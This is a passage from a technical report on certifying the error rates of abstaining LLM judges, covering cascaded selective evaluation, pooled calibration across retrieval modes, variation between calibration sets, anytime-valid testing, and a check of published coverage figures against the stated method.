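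2. Run fixed-sequence testing for Mistral-7B on all 500 labelled items, at target α and error level 0.033.
3. Remove the items that Mistral-7B accepts at its certified threshold.
4. Run the same procedure for GPT-3.5-turbo on the remaining items, then remove what it accepts.
5. Run it for GPT-4-turbo on whatever is left. The cascade abstains on items that all three decline.

The risk of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the three judges' risks on the items they decide, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's risk does. Each judge's risk exceeds α with probability at most δ/3, so by the union bound the cascade's risk exceeds α with probability at most δ.

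The proof treats the thresholds of the earlier judges as given, although the same labels selected them. This probably errs on the safe side. Mistral-7B's search stops when newly added items make the test fail, and those items must include at least one that Mistral-7B got wrong. The same items then go into the pool for GPT-3.5-turbo. If the two judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, that pool is slightly harder than the items GPT-3.5-turbo will judge in use.

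Dividing δ equally among three judges raises z from 1.28 to 1.83, which reduces coverage about as much as discarding half the labels. For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c and 500 labels, typical certified coverage falls from 36% to 26%, before any loss from searching over thresholds. At a 10% target, a judge with no disagreements needs at least 33 accepted calibration items instead of 22, and a judge with one disagreement needs 51 instead of 38. A cascade in which all three judges contribute therefore has to accept at least 99 calibration items. A judge that certifies nothing still uses up its third of δ.

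The later judges also have fewer labels. If Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo accept 100 calibration items each, GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge in the cascade, has 300 left. At an error level of 0.033, a judge with R(c) = 0.2c needs about 410 labels before a typical calibration set certifies any threshold. R(c) may be higher than 0.2c here, because the remaining items are the ones the two earlier judges abstained on and are probably harder.

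Requiring every judge to meet α separately also reduces coverage. Suppose a cascade has two judges and 500 labels. The first accepts 150 items with 6 disagreements, and the second accepts 100 of the others with 9. Together they have 15 disagreements in 250, which passes the exact test at α = δ = 0.10. Under the procedure of Jung and colleagues, each judge is tested separately at δ = 0.05. The first passes. The second fails because the test allows only 4 disagreements in 100, and the first judge's low disagreement rate can't offset the excess. The second judge then needs a stricter threshold, if one passes at all, and the cascade could lose up to 20 percentage points of coverage.

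In return, the user gets a stronger guarantee, that no judge in the cascade exceeds α on the items it decides. This is useful to someone who plans to report the cheap judge's verdicts separately, but someone who cares only about the overall agreement rate doesn't need it. Despite these drawbacks, the cascade certified coverage of more than 50% on both of Jung and colleagues' main datasets.

### Pooling the errors of two modes

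*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* takes the opposite approach. In it, Badshah and colleagues let a judge search the web. The judge first decides from memory. If it is too uncertain, it reads the top three search results and decides again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains.

Each mode has its own uncertainty threshold, and the developer chooses both together. They first run both modes on every calibration item. For each pair of thresholds, they count the items accepted in either mode and the wrong verdicts among them, then compute a single exact bound on the error rate at the full δ. They choose the pair that accepts the most items with a bound no higher than α. Because one bound covers both modes, δ isn't split between them and neither needs its own minimum count. An accurate first mode can also make up for a weaker second one, so the error rate among verdicts made after a search may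 exceed α as long as the overall error rate doesn't.

Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using half for calibration and δ = 0.05. The table shows average coverage over 100 random splits for answers from Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | TriviaQA, α = 0.10 / 0.20 | PopQA, α = 0.10 / 0.20 | NQ-Open, α = 0.10 / 0.20 | HotpotQA, α = 0.10 / 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
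| Qwen3-4B | 39% / 91% | 1% / 100% | 3% / 14% | 4% / 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 2% / 82% | 4% / 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% / 100% | 89% / 100% | 5% / 81% | 26% / 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% / 100% | 88% / 100% | 20% / 83% | 30% / 85% |

Coverage was mostly lower when the judges assessed answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. For these answers, the best judge covered 53% on HotpotQA at a 20% target.

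The second mode accounts for much of this coverage. At a 20% target, Qwen3-8B covered 7% of NQ-Open from memory alone and 82% with both modes. Badshah and colleagues credit the web evidence, but the second mode's prompt also seems to improve the judge's verdicts or its confidence score considerably. When they ran this mode with its usual prompt but no search results, coverage on HotpotQA at a 20% target was 57%, compared with 5% from memory alone and 74% with real results. At a 10% target, coverage was 9% without search results and 4% with them. The paper doesn't compare pooled calibration with a separate test for each mode, so the results don't show how much coverage the pooling added.

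### What the missing correction would cost

The pooled method has its own multiple-testing problem. A set of 1,000 calibration items can produce up to 1,000 candidate thresholds for each mode, and so up to a million pairs. Badshah and colleagues don't correct for this in their main results, but in an appendix they report coverage with δ divided by the number of pairs. Each cell shows coverage with Qwen3-8B as the judge, first without the correction and then with it.

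| Target risk α | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ-Open | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63% → 1% | 87% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 0.15 | 91% → 64% | 100% → 93% | 24% → 0% | 49% → 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 82% → 5% | 74% → 30% |
| 0.25 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 96% → 72% |

At targets of 20% and above, the correction removes almost no coverage on the two easy datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, but much more on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, as Badshah and colleagues report. At 10%, contrary to their description, it removes almost all coverage on the easy datasets too.

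The margin for sampling error explains the pattern. Dividing δ = 0.05 among a million pairs leaves 0.00000005 for each, which raises z from 1.645 to about 5.3 and widens the margin as much as discarding nine in ten labels would. At a 20% target, the margin is nearly seven points even if the judge accepts all 1,000 calibration items, so the observed error rate has to be about 13% or lower. The judge's error rate over all items is 12% on PopQA, where it meets the target without abstaining, and 16% on TriviaQA, where it loses a little coverage. On NQ-Open and HotpotQA the rates are 22% and 24%, and it loses a lot. At a 10% target, the observed rate has to be about 5%, which this judge can't reach on any of the four datasets without declining most items.

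Dividing δ by a million is far more cautious than necessary, because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same items. Badshah and colleagues expect that a less conservative correction would bring coverage much closer to the uncorrected figures, which is plausible, but they don't test one. A developer could use an option from *Learn then Test*, which uses some of the labels to order the candidates and the rest to test them in that order. Setting aside half the labels reduces coverage about as much as splitting δ = 0.05 among five tests.

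Without the correction, the guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds that the developer fixed before looking at the labels, not to the pair that the search picks. The search chooses among a million candidates and tends to pick pairs whose errors happen to be underrepresented in the calibration set, so the true probability of ending up above α may be more than δ. The paper doesn't establish how much more.

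In Badshah and colleagues' experiments, the mean error rate on test items was at or below the target for all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. But δ limits the share of calibration sets that lead to a threshold with an error rate above the target, and they don't report that share. On PopQA at a 10% target, Qwen3-8B's mean error rate was 9%, and error rates in the study typically varied by one or two points between splits. Some splits therefore probably had measured error above 10%, although part of that variation comes from the test items. A developer who adopts the uncorrected thresholds can reasonably expect an error rate near or below the target, but doesn't have the 95% assurance that δ = 0.05 suggests.

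## How results vary from one calibration set to the next

The coverage figures so far are for a typical calibration set, but a developer's own set may not be typical. Two developers with the same judge, the same target and 500 labels each will usually certify different thresholds because they labelled different items.

### Two ways to state the promise

Write D for the calibration set, λ(D) for the confidence threshold that the procedure picks from it, and R(λ) for the judge's true disagreement risk at threshold λ. The marginal guarantee is

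P(the verdict differs from the human label, given that the judge answers) ≤ α

where the probability covers the draw of D as well as the draw of the new item. It therefore limits an average over calibration sets. (Sets that lead to higher coverage count for more, because they produce more verdicts.) The calibration-conditional guarantee is

P(R(λ(D)) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Only the calibration set D is random here. Once the developer has drawn D, the true risk is fixed, and the guarantee limits the probability of drawing a D for which that risk is too high. This is usually called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee (*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, 2022).

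Suppose half of all calibration sets led to a true risk of 5% and the other half to 15%, with equal coverage. The marginal guarantee would hold at α = 0.10 because the risk would average 10% across calibration sets. But a team with a calibration set from the worse half would have 15% disagreement for as long as it used the resulting threshold.

A team that labels a single calibration set needs the calibration-conditional guarantee. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) make this argument about hospitals in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. A hospital calibrates a model once and then uses it on many patients, whereas the marginal guarantee describes what would happen if the hospital recalibrated repeatedly on fresh data. The marginal guarantee suits someone who calibrates many times, such as a company that sets up a separate judge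 for each of 300 customers and cares about the total number of wrong verdicts. Each customer would still want the conditional guarantee.

Jung and colleagues provide the conditional guarantee for their judges, as do Badshah and colleagues for the judge that searches the web. *SCOPE* provides the marginal guarantee.

### How far a single calibration can stray

In conformal prediction, coverage means the chance that the returned set contains the true label. This report calls that chance the level, to avoid confusion with a judge's coverage. An exact formula describes how the level varies between calibration sets. With n labels and a 90% target, the standard method sorts the n calibration scores and sets its cut-off at the score ranked 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 500 labels, that is the 451st score. The 451st of 500 random scores will rarely fall exactly at the 90% point of the whole population,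 so the true level differs from one calibration set to the next.

Vladimir Vovk studied this kind of validity in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the true level follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 500 labels, the distribution is Beta(451, 50), which has a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the formula is exact only under certain conditions, and otherwise the Beta distribution is a lower bound on the level. The table applies the formula to other label counts.

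| Calibration labels | Standard deviation of the true level | Calibrations below 90% | Calibrations below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 35% | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 43% | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 45% | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 47% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 48% | under 0.1% |

Adding labels reduces how far calibrations fall below the target, but not how often. Even with 1,000 labels, nearly half fall below it, though seldom by much.

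Two papers from December 2025 tested how much results vary between small calibration sets. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) wrote *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* for engineers who replace slow physical simulations with fast learned models. They drew synthetic prediction errors from a known distribution so they could compute the true level exactly, and repeated the calibration 10,000 times with 1,000 labels and with 100. At 1,000 labels, they judged the spread small enough for the marginal guarantee to be informative. At 100, about 46% of calibrations had a true level below 90%, and about 10% were below 86%, although the marginal guarantee placed the average between 90% and 91%.

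Kladny and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 real images of colon tissue to sort them into nine types. They calibrated it on many separate sets of 10, 50 or 200 images and measured the level on held-out images. The average level was above 90% at every size, as the theory guarantees. But with 10 labels, 19% of the calibrations had a level below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta formula predicts. With 200 labels, almost none of the calibrations fell below 85%.

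Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose requiring a minimum level with a stated confidence, which is the calibration-conditional guarantee again. To have 95% confidence of at least a 90% level, a user with 100 labels has to put the cut-off at the 96th score instead of the 91st. This raises the average level to about 95% and makes the prediction sets larger. With 1,000 labels, the average would only have to rise to about 91.5%. The same allowance for sampling error reduces an abstaining judge's coverage.

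The guaranteed level also depends on the formula used to calculate it. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) quotes a simpler bound, under which the true level is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²). For 500 labels, α = 0.10 and 90% confidence, γ is 4.8 points, so this bound guarantees a level of only 85.2%, while the exact Beta distribution gives 88.3%.

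### Risk, coverage and measured agreement

The Beta formula doesn't carry over exactly to an abstaining judge, whose disagreement risk is a rate among the items it answers. If it answers 250 of 500 calibration items, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points around a true risk of 10%. Three different quantities then vary from draw to draw:

- the true risk at the threshold the developer ends up with,
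- the coverage at that threshold,
- the agreement that the developer measures if they check the judge on a finite test set.

A calibration-conditional guarantee limits how often the true risk exceeds α. It doesn't limit coverage, which can vary widely between calibration sets.

Take the judge with R(c) = 0.2c again, with 500 labels and α = δ = 0.10. A typical calibration set certifies 36% coverage, where about 178 items clear the threshold and the true risk is 7.1%. The observed disagreement rate among 178 items has a standard deviation of

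√(0.071 × 0.929 / 178) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. If a calibration set makes the judge look 1.9 points worse than it is, the developer has to tighten the threshold until the true risk has fallen by about that much. Risk falls by 0.2 points for each point of coverage, so this costs 1.9 / 0.2, or roughly ten points of coverage. The full figure is nearer twelve, because a tighter threshold accepts fewer items and so has to pass a stricter test.

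The exact test gives much the same answer. The table shows how likely this judge is to pass at several thresholds.

| Coverage at the threshold | Calibration items accepted | True risk | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 65 | 2.6% | 3 | 91% |
| 21% | 104 | 4.2% | 6 | 85% |
| 28% | 140 | 5.6% | 9 | 74% |
| 36% | 178 | 7.1% | 12 | 50% |
| 40% | 200 | 8.0% | 14 | 36% |
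| 45% | 225 | 9.0% | 16 | 19% |
| 50% | 250 | 10.0% | 18 | 8% |

If a set that passes at one threshold also passes at the stricter ones, the last column is roughly the chance of certifying at least that much coverage. About two thirds of developers would then land between 21% and 46%. At one end of that range the developer escalates 7,900 of every 10,000 items, and at the other 5,400, with the same judge and the same number of labels. (This ignores the cost of searching for the threshold, which adds more variation.)

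Comparing two judges by their coverage from one calibration set each is therefore unreliable. If both judges had this curve, the difference between their certified coverages would have a standard deviation of about 17 points. A developer can compare them more reliably by calibrating both on the same items, which cancels some of the chance variation, and by resampling the labels to see how stable the difference is.

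Once the threshold is fixed, the developer can measure coverage by running the judge on thousands of unlabelled pairs and counting how many it answers. But the count doesn't show whether low coverage is due to a weak judge or an unlucky calibration sample.

Measuring the risk of a certified threshold requires new human labels, because the threshold was certified for its low error rate on the calibration items. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, recommends fixing the threshold on one labelled set and then auditing it on another, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate and of how often the system defers. The audit also has sampling error. If the judge answers 356 of 1,000 new pairs with a true risk of 7.1%, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

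Zwart also shows, using twelve tests of chemical toxicity, that methods with the same guarantee can produce sets of different sizes. The task has two possible labels, so a set containing both is a refusal to decide. With a 90% target, the marginal method produced sets with an average of 1.41 labels. An exact calibration-conditional correction at δ = 0.10 raised the average to 1.54, and a cruder but also valid correction raised it to 1.78. A user who knew only that the 90% target was met with 90% confidence could not tell which of the two corrections had been used.

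### What a guarantee success rate measures

To test a calibration method, researchers randomly split a large labelled dataset into calibration and test items, calibrate on the first group, and check whether agreement on the test items reaches the target. They repeat this many times, and the guarantee success rate is the share of splits in which agreement reaches the target. Jung and colleagues use 1,000 splits with 500 calibration labels in their main experiments, and later judge studies have copied the design.

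With δ = 0.10, the success rate should be about 90% or higher. A rate close to 100% suggests that the method is more cautious than the user asked for and is losing coverage. The success rate also differs from the average agreement over all splits, which can meet the target even when a large share of the splits miss it.

When a developer leaves no margin for sampling error, the true risk is as likely to be above α as below it, so only about half of the splits succeed. Extra labels bring the true risk closer to α but don't make it more likely to fall below α, as in the Beta table above.

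A success rate only approximates the quantity that δ limits, because researchers compare the target with measured agreement, not true agreement. Suppose the judge answers 300 test items and the target is 90% agreement. A threshold with 91% true agreement will appear to miss the target about 24% of the time, and one with 89% true agreement will appear to meet it about 33% of the time.

In his simulations, Zwart calibrated each rule on 100 labels with a 90% coverage target, then checked it on 100 further items. The marginal method missed the target in 40.75% of runs, the exact calibration-conditional correction in 9.6%, and the cruder correction in 0.04%. With an unlimited test set, the Beta distribution gives miss rates of 45% for the marginal method and 5.8% for the exact correction. The small test set therefore made the exact correction look worse than it was, with a miss rate close to the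 allowed δ = 0.10. It made the marginal method look slightly better, partly because a score of exactly 90 out of 100 counts as a success.

Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this extra noise in the conformal case. With n calibration labels, testing on m items multiplies the variance of the level by (n + m + 1)/m. For 500 calibration labels, the standard deviation rises from 1.3 points to 1.4 with 5,000 test items, 1.9 with 500, and 3.3 with 100. With only 100 test items, most of the observed spread comes from the choice of test items rather than from calibration.

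Running more random splits doesn't remove this noise. A thousand independent runs would estimate a 90% success rate to within about one percentage point, but random splits aren't independent because they all reuse one dataset. When the calibration half gets more of the easy items, the test half gets more of the hard ones, and any peculiarity of the dataset affects every split.

Test noise can't explain every low success rate, though. If a threshold's true risk is within the target, measured agreement will reach the target at least about half the time, however small the test set. A method that achieves δ = 0.10 should therefore show a success rate of at least about 45%, and usually far more. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran the procedure of Jung and colleagues with other judges, again with 500 labels, δ = 0.10 and 1,000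 splits. On one dataset the success rate was as low as 37%.

Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence scores that put items in the wrong order, so that risk doesn't fall steadily as confidence rises. When they trained a better score, success rates went up. But under strict fixed-sequence testing, a bad ordering should reduce coverage but not break validity, so the failures probably had another cause too, such as a search that continued past a failed threshold or calibration items that differed from the test items.

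### Trying again after a disappointing result

A team that certifies 21% coverage may well have drawn an unlucky calibration set, and it may be tempted to label another 500 items in the hope of higher coverage. For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c, the higher coverage from two calibration sets is on average about seven percentage points above the coverage from a single set.

Some of that extra coverage comes from certifying thresholds whose true risk exceeds the target. Risk rises with coverage, so the draw with the highest certified coverage also has the highest true risk. If any draw produces a threshold that exceeds the target risk, a team that keeps the draw with the highest coverage will end up using such a threshold. With δ = 0.10 for each draw, the chance of that happening is up to 19% with two draws and 41% with five.

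Agreeing to accept the second result whatever it is doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a team redraws only if its first coverage is below the median, and then keeps the second draw. Calibration sets that make the judge look better than it is give high coverage, so the team never replaces them. Its chance of using a bad threshold is up to 15%, because the first draw contributes up to 10 percentage points and the second, which happens half the time, adds up to 5 more.

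*Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests an extreme version, in which an adversary draws 20 calibration sets and uses the one with the lowest true level. The standard method then systematically falls short of its target. A team could make the same choice without malice, because the draw with the lowest level also tends to give the smallest, most useful-looking prediction sets. The paper's remedy is to round the threshold upward on a random grid shared by all the draws, so that they usually give the same threshold. With 20 draws and the paper's strictest reported setting, the probability that they don't all agree is at most 19%. The required number of labels grows with the inverse square of the permitted chance that two draws differ, which probably rules the method out for a team with a few hundred labels.

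Adding labels to the first set is less wasteful than replacing it, but it also breaks the guarantee if the team decides to do so after seeing the result. Suppose a team tests a single threshold, whose true risk is just above 10%, on 500 labels. If it fails, the team adds 500 more and tests it on all 1,000. Each test has a 10% chance of passing the threshold by mistake. Because the tests share 500 labels, the combined chance is about 15% rather than 20%. It would rise further if the team kept adding labels and retesting.

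| What the team does, with each test at δ = 0.10 unless stated | Chance of using a bad threshold, at most |
|---|---|
| Calibrates once | 10% |
| Redraws if coverage is below the median, then keeps the second result | 15% |
| Adds 500 labels after one threshold fails, then retests it | about 15% |
| Draws two sets and keeps the higher coverage | 19% |
| Draws five sets and keeps the highest coverage | 41% |
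| Plans two tests in advance, each at δ = 0.05 | 10% |

The last row shows the simplest valid way to allow for a second try. The team plans beforehand to test at 500 labels and, if the result is poor, again at 1,000, and it splits δ between the two tests. For the judge with R(c) = 0.2c, splitting δ lowers typical certified coverage from 36% to 30% at the first test and from 40% to 37% at the second. A team that expects to need all 1,000 labels can give most of δ to the second test.

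Calibrating a new judge counts as a new attempt. If a team changes the prompt after a poor result and calibrates again on fresh labels, the new certificate is valid by itself, but the chance that the team ends up using a bad threshold is again larger than δ. A team can redraw the calibration set without raising this chance only if the reason has nothing to do with the result. For example, it may learn that the annotators had the wrong instructions, and would have discarded their labels whatever the result.

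A team that doesn't know how many times it will check its results can use a test designed for repeated checks. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value needs a sample size fixed in advance, while an e-process, a kind of running score, stays valid however often someone inspects it. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) applies this idea to calibration. With probability at least 1 minus the error level, every threshold its method returns as the labels accumulate is safe. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) has the same aim for a growing calibration set.

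An e-process works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge's risk is at least some target, here 10%. The stake starts at 1. Each time the judge answers and agrees with the human label, the stake grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. Each time it answers and disagrees, the stake changes by a factor of 0.05/0.10, which halves it. If the true risk is 10%, the expected stake stays at 1, and if the risk is higher, the expected stake shrinks. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. The team can therefore check after every label and certify the threshold as soon as the stake reaches 10.

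In the example from the first section, the judge answered 250 calibration items with 15 disagreements. The stake would be 10.06, just above the 10 needed to pass. With 16 disagreements it would be 4.8, and the team would need more labels, whereas the exact test allows 18. The stake-based test allows three fewer disagreements because it lets the team add labels and keep testing. If the judge starts out perfectly, the stake reaches 10 after 43 agreements in a row, compared with 22 for the exact test. The team could also finish in 22, but only by betting the whole stake on each item, and a single disagreement would then end the test for good.

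The method also works well with fixed-sequence testing. The team can keep a separate stake for each threshold on its list and certify a threshold once its stake and those of all stricter thresholds have each reached 10 at some point. The guarantee holds for the same reason as in the ordinary version, but an early run of errors only delays the search instead of ending it.

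## Coverage reported for Cascaded Selective Evaluation

Most of the coverage figures so far come from an invented judge with a simple curve. Jung and colleagues measured coverage with a cascade of real judges: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results don't show what a current judge could cover.

The experiments use three datasets. TL;DR contains online posts with pairs of summaries, and several people compared each pair. ChatArena contains about 5,200 comparisons of chatbot answers to real users, with one human label each. Auto-J is a small benchmark for testing judges, which also has one label per item but allows ties. Without abstaining, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label on about 78% of ChatArena items and 63.2% of Auto-J items. Jung and colleagues suggest that the extra "tie" label may explain the lower agreement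 on Auto-J.

The experiments used 392 calibration labels for Auto-J and 500 for the other two, with δ = 0.10 and 1,000 random splits. The table compares the cascade with the baseline from the second section, GPT-4-turbo alone at an uncorrected threshold, which leaves no margin for sampling error.

| Dataset and target agreement | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: success rate | GPT-4-turbo, uncorrected: coverage | GPT-4-turbo, uncorrected: success rate |
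|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

### Why the comparison does not show the cost of certification

At first sight, certification seems to lose almost no coverage. The success rate rises from about half to 90%, while coverage falls by two points on TL;DR, barely changes on Auto-J and rises by two points on ChatArena.

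But the two systems use different judges. The cascade can answer an item that GPT-4-turbo would decline, as long as Mistral-7B or GPT-3.5-turbo is confident about it. These extra answers raise coverage, while the allowance for sampling error lowers it, and the table shows only the net result. To isolate the coverage lost to certification, one would have to run the same cascade with uncorrected thresholds, or GPT-4-turbo alone with a certified threshold. Jung and colleagues report neither, and they don't state which confidence score the uncorrected baseline uses, so the two systems may differ in that too.

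The gap formula gives a rough estimate of the hidden coverage loss. On ChatArena, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with people on 21.5% of all items. Its uncorrected threshold met the 85% agreement target in about half of the splits, so its disagreement at 60.9% coverage was probably close to 15%. Between those two points, disagreement rises by about 0.17 points for each point of coverage. If that slope stays the same at lower coverage, a typical set of 500 labels would certify GPT-4-turbo alone at about 42% coverage, a loss of about 19 points, even if the developer tested only the right threshold.

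Two other baselines use no labels to set the threshold. They treat the confidence score as a probability and accept any verdict whose confidence is at least the target agreement. The baseline with all three judges covered 64.6% of TL;DR, 79.7% of ChatArena and 84.4% of Auto-J, but met the target in fewer than 1% of splits on each. The baseline with GPT-4-turbo alone covered 95.2% of ChatArena and met the target in 0.1% of splits.

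### Coverage at other targets

The data behind the figures in the paper by Jung and colleagues cover more targets. The agreement columns show the mean, lowest and highest agreement across the 1,000 runs. The last column shows the share of the cascade's verdicts that came from each of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Mean agreement | Lowest and highest run | Share of verdicts by judge |
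|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 70% | 96.0% | 72.2% | 70.5–74.2% | 87 / 7 / 6 |
| TL;DR | 75% | 86.6% | 76.2% | 74.3–79.2% | 74 / 11 / 15 |
| TL;DR | 80% | 77.9% | 81.3% | 79.1–84.4% | 59 / 16 / 25 |
| TL;DR | 85% | 67.6% | 86.1% | 84.2–88.8% | 39 / 27 / 34 |
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.9% | 88.6–92.4% | 28 / 28 / 44 |
| TL;DR | 95% | 28.9% | 95.6% | 94.0–96.6% | 50 / 24 / 26 |
| ChatArena | 70% | 100% | 73.3% | 72.7–74.1% | 100 / 0 / 0 |
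| ChatArena | 75% | 99.9% | 75.2% | 74.1–76.8% | 94 / 5 / 1 |
| ChatArena | 80% | 79.1% | 81.7% | 79.2–83.1% | 40 / 48 / 12 |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 86.2% | 84.3–87.3% | 24 / 59 / 18 |
| ChatArena | 90% | 48.1% | 90.8% | 89.0–92.0% | 24 / 50 / 26 |
| Auto-J | 60% | 87.4% | 62.4% | 60.8–64.3% | 83 / 7 / 10 |
| Auto-J | 65% | 74.5% | 69.1% | 64.7–70.1% | 78 / 9 / 13 |
| Auto-J | 70% | 60.8% | 71.6% | 69.9–73.2% | 73 / 14 / 13 |
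| Auto-J | 75% | 49.8% | 77.3% | 75.0–79.8% | 64 / 19 / 18 |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 82.1% | 79.3–83.3% | 49 / 22 / 29 |

On TL;DR, each five-point increase in the target up to 90% lowers coverage by 9 to 12 points, but raising it from 90% to 95% lowers coverage by 27 points. Most of that loss comes from the two stronger judges. The share of all items judged by GPT-4-turbo falls from 24% to 7%, and the share judged by GPT-3.5-turbo falls from 16% to 7%. Mistral-7B's share hardly changes, going from 16% to 15%.

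None of the 1,000 runs missed its target by more than 1.4 percentage points. If a developer could count on that limit, an unlucky calibration set would do little harm.

### Answers from unseen chatbots

Coverage fell when Jung and colleagues calibrated on one group of ChatArena's chatbots and tested on another. The success rate in this experiment, described in the first section, stayed above 90%.

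| Target agreement | Coverage, ordinary random splits | Coverage, unseen chatbots | Mean agreement, unseen chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 79.1% | 72.1% | 80.8% |
| 85% | 63.2% | 55.4% | 85.2% |
| 90% | 48.1% | 31.8% | 90.1% |

Jung and colleagues describe the loss of coverage as small, which is reasonable for targets from 75% to 85%, where the cascade loses seven to nine points. At a 90% target, it loses a third of its coverage, and escalations rise from 5,190 to 6,820 per 10,000 items.

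At the 90% target, the cascade answered fewer items than on ordinary splits and agreed with people slightly less often on those it answered. Stricter thresholds alone would normally have raised agreement, so these items were probably harder for the judges.

The test is also fairly mild, because both groups of chatbots came from the same collection. A developer whose next chatbot is much better than any in the calibration set might see a larger change.

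### Cheaper cascades

Jung and colleagues also measured the cost of calling OpenAI's models, relative to making one GPT-4 call per item. Simulating each annotator to measure a judge's confidence adds calls.

At the 85% target on ChatArena, the cascade covered 60.9% of items when imitating one annotator and 63.2% when imitating five. Its cost rose from 0.655 to 2.849 times that of asking GPT-4 once per item. Jung and colleagues report a saving of up to 40%, but that is relative to prompting GPT-4 the same number of times on every item.

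For 10,000 items, going from one imitation to five costs about as much as 21,900 extra GPT-4 calls and avoids 230 escalations. A developer who sends abstentions to people would therefore save money if a human label cost more than about 95 GPT-4 calls.

Another experiment removed GPT-4 from the cascade and added Mixtral-8×7B, an open-weight model, between Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Both cascades imitated one annotator and had an 80% target on ChatArena.

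| System | Coverage | Mean agreement | Success rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering everything | 100% | 77.8% | 13.9% | 1.000 |
| Cascade with GPT-4 | 77.6% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 0.215 |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 68.3% | 80.3% | 90.8% | 0.126 |

The weaker cascade reached the same agreement by abstaining more often. For every 10,000 items, it saves the cost of 890 GPT-4 calls but abstains on 930 more items. If people label those items, it is cheaper overall only if a human label costs less than about one GPT-4 call. It makes more sense for someone who can discard undecided items, for instance when filtering training data, or who can't send data to GPT-4.

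### Checking the figures against the calibration method

These coverages are higher than the stated calibration method should allow. Each of the three judges has to pass the exact test at an error level of δ/3, about 0.033.

The simplest case to check is ChatArena at the 70% target, where the reported coverage is 100% and every verdict came from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B must therefore have passed the exact test at full coverage in essentially every run. The test allows at most 130 disagreements with people in 500 labels. Mistral-7B disagreed with people on 26.7% of items, so the expected number is 133 or 134, and only about 38% of calibration sets should pass. In the rest, Mistral-7B should have abstained on some items, which would then have gone to GPT-3.5-turbo. Even if the full δ of 0.10 were used for Mistral-7B instead of being divided among the judges, only about 62% should pass.

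The main results show the same problem. At the 90% target on TL;DR, the cascade covered 55.7% of items, which would be about 279 of the 500 calibration labels. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 79 each and GPT-4-turbo about 121, based on their shares of the verdicts. At an error level of 0.033, the exact test allows two disagreements in 79 and five in 121. The three judges could therefore have disagreed with at most nine of the 279 labels, or 3.2%, but they disagreed with 9.1% on the test items.

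Some gap between calibration and test disagreement is normal, because a calibration set that has few disagreements by chance is more likely to pass. But if the cascade's true disagreement risk were 9.1%, the chance of nine or fewer disagreements in 279 items would be about 1 in 10,000, so chance can't explain the gap in a typical run.

The table repeats the calculation for all three datasets. The limits depend on how the accepted items divide among the judges, and the published shares are averages. The table therefore also gives the limit under a much more lenient test, which pools all the accepted items and uses the full δ of 0.10.

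| Dataset and target | Labels accepted by each judge | Disagreements allowed for each judge | Combined limit | Limit with one pooled test at δ = 0.10 | Reported mean disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 79 / 79 / 121 | 2 / 2 / 5 | 3.2% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 75 / 186 / 55 | 5 / 18 / 3 | 8.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 82 / 36 / 48 | 9 / 2 / 4 | 9.0% | 15.7% | 17.9% |

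The reported disagreement exceeds even the lenient limit in all three cases. On TL;DR, a cascade with a true risk of 9.1% would pass the pooled test only about one time in five.

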